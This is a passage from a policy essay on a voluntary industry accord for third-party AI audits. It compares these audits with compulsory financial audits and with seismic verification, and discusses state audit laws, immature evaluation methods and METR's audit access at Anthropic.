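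So the Accord did not cause the legislative deadlock, though it may prolong it. The evidence of displacement would be stronger if senators who had supported a compulsory scheme dropped it and gave the Accord as their reason. The companies' clause about possibly codifying the steps "over time" doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't commit them to a bill or a date. For now, a weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws would threaten compulsory audits more directly than a pledge does, because it could stop Illinois from enforcing a duty it has already enacted.

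### What AI audits still lack as a precedent

Most listed companies already had audits when Congress made them compulsory, so legislators knew the duty was affordable and thousands of accountants were available to do the work. AI auditing is far less established. Six companies have promised to engage an auditor, but there are few experienced teams, and most earlier assessments were too shallow to reach even AAL-1.

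The methods are also less settled. Accountants could check a company's books against its bank statements, and seismologists could check their estimates against an explosion of known size. AI auditors rarely have such a reference point. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and notes that people disagree about which risks matter most. Redactions make this worse because other researchers can't learn from methods and evidence they can't see.

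AI audits do share one strength with the seismic project. Both have tested a claim that opponents might otherwise use to block a law. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with access to staff and sensitive research data, and there is no public evidence that this harmed Anthropic's business. A rival that tells legislators such access is impossible will now have to explain why Anthropic could manage it. The example would be more persuasive if a less willing company had done the same, just as Soviet consent was more informative than an American ally's would have been.

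Public authorities could increasingly take over from voluntary arrangements in AI auditing too, as the SEC did for company accounts. California is to develop standards, Virginia may license auditors, and Illinois will require audits. The signatories of the Accord could help by publishing the scope, methods and terms of access of their audits, even where the findings have to stay confidential. Regulators could then copy these arrangements and see which parts were too weak. Otherwise, Illinois may have to enforce "best practices" in 2028 without knowing how the voluntary audits were done.
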